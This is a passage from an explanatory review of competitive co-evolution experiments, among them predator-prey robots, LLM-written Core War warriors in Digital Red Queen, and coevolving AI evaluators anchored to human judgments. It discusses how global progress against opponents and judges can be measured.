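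The evidence for global progress is weaker. Against the final prey, predators from generation 140,000 did significantly better than those from generation 30,000, but not than those from generation 40,000. With only five runs, the test could have missed a modest gain. The final prey also came from the same runs as the predators, so they were not fully independent opponents.

Simione and Nolfi measured the complexity of the robots' behavior by how much their movements changed from moment to moment. Robots with better results tended to behave in more complex ways, but some improvements made behavior simpler, so measuring complexity cannot replace testing performance.

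*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compared a later version of the filter with three archive methods, with ten runs of 75 billion steps for each. The archive methods tested robots against 10 past opponents drawn at random. All four methods produced progress in the long run, so archives don't always cause harmful overfitting, but only the filter produced steady improvement from phase to phase. The researchers then tested the best predator and prey from each run against all 40 of the best opponents:

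| Method | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Archive without weaker opponents | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive shared by ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Filter | 0.57 | 0.72 |

A predator that performs well on average can still fail against specific prey. For example, one generally effective predator from the filter method spins harmlessly in place when it meets a particular prey that moves back and forth.

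### Digital Red Queen

Opponents from outside the experiment give a more independent test. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to crash one another. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified the warriors. In each round, an evolutionary search looked for a warrior that did well against the champions of up to K previous rounds. The winner became that round's champion and did not change again.

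A single round produces specialists. Kumar and colleagues ran the search once against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors defeated or tied 96% of the 294, but the average one defeated or tied only 28%.

They then ran the multi-round version from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs. The share of these programs that a champion defeated or tied, which they call its generality, rose over the rounds. This is evidence that the champions improved against programs other than their predecessors, although a warrior can also gain generality by surviving without winning, since ties count.

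They also counted three-way cycles among the champions. Raising K from 1 to 10 reduced these by 77%. The method itself causes some of this drop, because a longer history makes the search favor warriors that do well against more of the champions being counted. But generality rose for every value of K, including K = 1, where cycles were most common. A learning process can therefore cycle among some strategies while improving overall, which is also possible in the layered games that Czarnecki and colleagues describe.

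Over the rounds, warriors from different runs came to perform more similarly against the human-written programs, although their code did not become more similar. The trend was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. Change within each run also slowed, partly because each new champion made up a smaller share of the growing set of opponents.

### Progress against whom?

Global progress means improvement against all possible opponents, which no one can test in a game as large as Core War. Richter notes that most games have no absolute measure of quality, or none computable without playing every possible opponent. Researchers instead use the average score against a chosen set of opponents, so the ranking can depend on which opponents are in the set, as it does with Elo ratings. For example, if X beats 90% of aggressive opponents and 40% of cautious ones, while Y beats 60% of each,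 X has the higher average only if more than 40% of the opponents are aggressive.

Some claims depend less on the choice. If a new strategy does better than an old one against every opponent in the set, it has the higher average however we weight them. If the opponents are a random sample from some population, we can generalize to that population. If a warrior defeated or tied 80% of 317 randomly chosen programs, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. But we can't infer from a sample of human-written programs how the warrior would do against a strategy no person has tried.

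Giving every possible opponent equal weight would not help much, because most possible programs don't work. Random opponents have a similar drawback in training. They are always new, but as Simione and Nolfi point out, they never get stronger, so players don't learn to defeat strong ones.

Another standard is the worst case, or how badly a player does against the opponent best able to exploit it. In a two-player zero-sum game, this measure doesn't depend on a test set, and an equilibrium strategy has the best possible value. But an equilibrium strategy may not take advantage of weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, random play only breaks even against someone who always chooses rock. Simione and Nolfi use average performance partly because an equilibrium strategy need not do well on average. The worst case is also hard to measure, since failing to find a strong opponent doesn't prove that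 none exists.

A strategy makes "absolute" progress in a clear sense if it improves against every possible opponent or in the worst case. Most experiments measure something narrower, and their claims are only as general as the set of opponents they test against.

### When the evaluators evolve too

Tasks such as writing papers or proofs may have no fixed test. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) use AI agents as evaluators and let them evolve along with the agents they score. The search runs in epochs, and within each epoch one fixed evaluator scores every agent. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the evaluator only if the challenger does better on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with human judgments or known answers. After a replacement, the system discards all scores that depended on the old evaluator.

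The anchor can prevent evaluators from cycling. If the comparison is exact, accuracy on the anchor rises with every replacement, so an earlier evaluator can't return. If each measured accuracy is within η of the true value, a replacement can lower the true accuracy by at most 2η.

This guarantee doesn't cover the agents that write papers or proofs. An unchanged agent's score can fall when a stricter evaluator replaces the previous one, so scores from different epochs are not comparable. Iacob and colleagues therefore compared the finished agents using fixed panels of AI judges.

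A panel of four reviewers accepted 22% of the papers by a writer from a search with fixed evaluators, and 39% of the papers by a coevolved writer found at about the same cost. One of the reviewers came from the coevolving system, but without it the rates were 26% and 42%. Individual reviewers accepted between 2% and 81% of the coevolved writer's papers, so the average is a poor measure of absolute quality. The comparison between the writers is more convincing because every reviewer accepted more papers from the coevolved one, although the strictest reviewer's rates were only 2% and 1%.

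The advantage for proofs depends on the choice of judges. The best coevolved prover scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system for Olympiad problems. Without the coevolved grader's marks, the coevolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed system scored 4.08.

Computer programming offers a firmer test, because a program can check an agent's code by running it. Iacob and colleagues added an evolving code reviewer to a search on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks. The best agent from this search solved 82.1% of the tasks held back from it, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator.

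An anchor may also fail to penalize an important fault. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. In the coevolving system, Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The search then found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates but was less accurate on papers with known decisions. With this extra reward, the standard for replacing an evaluator changes between epochs. Accuracy on the anchor doesn't have to rise, so the anchor no longer rules out a return to an earlier evaluator.
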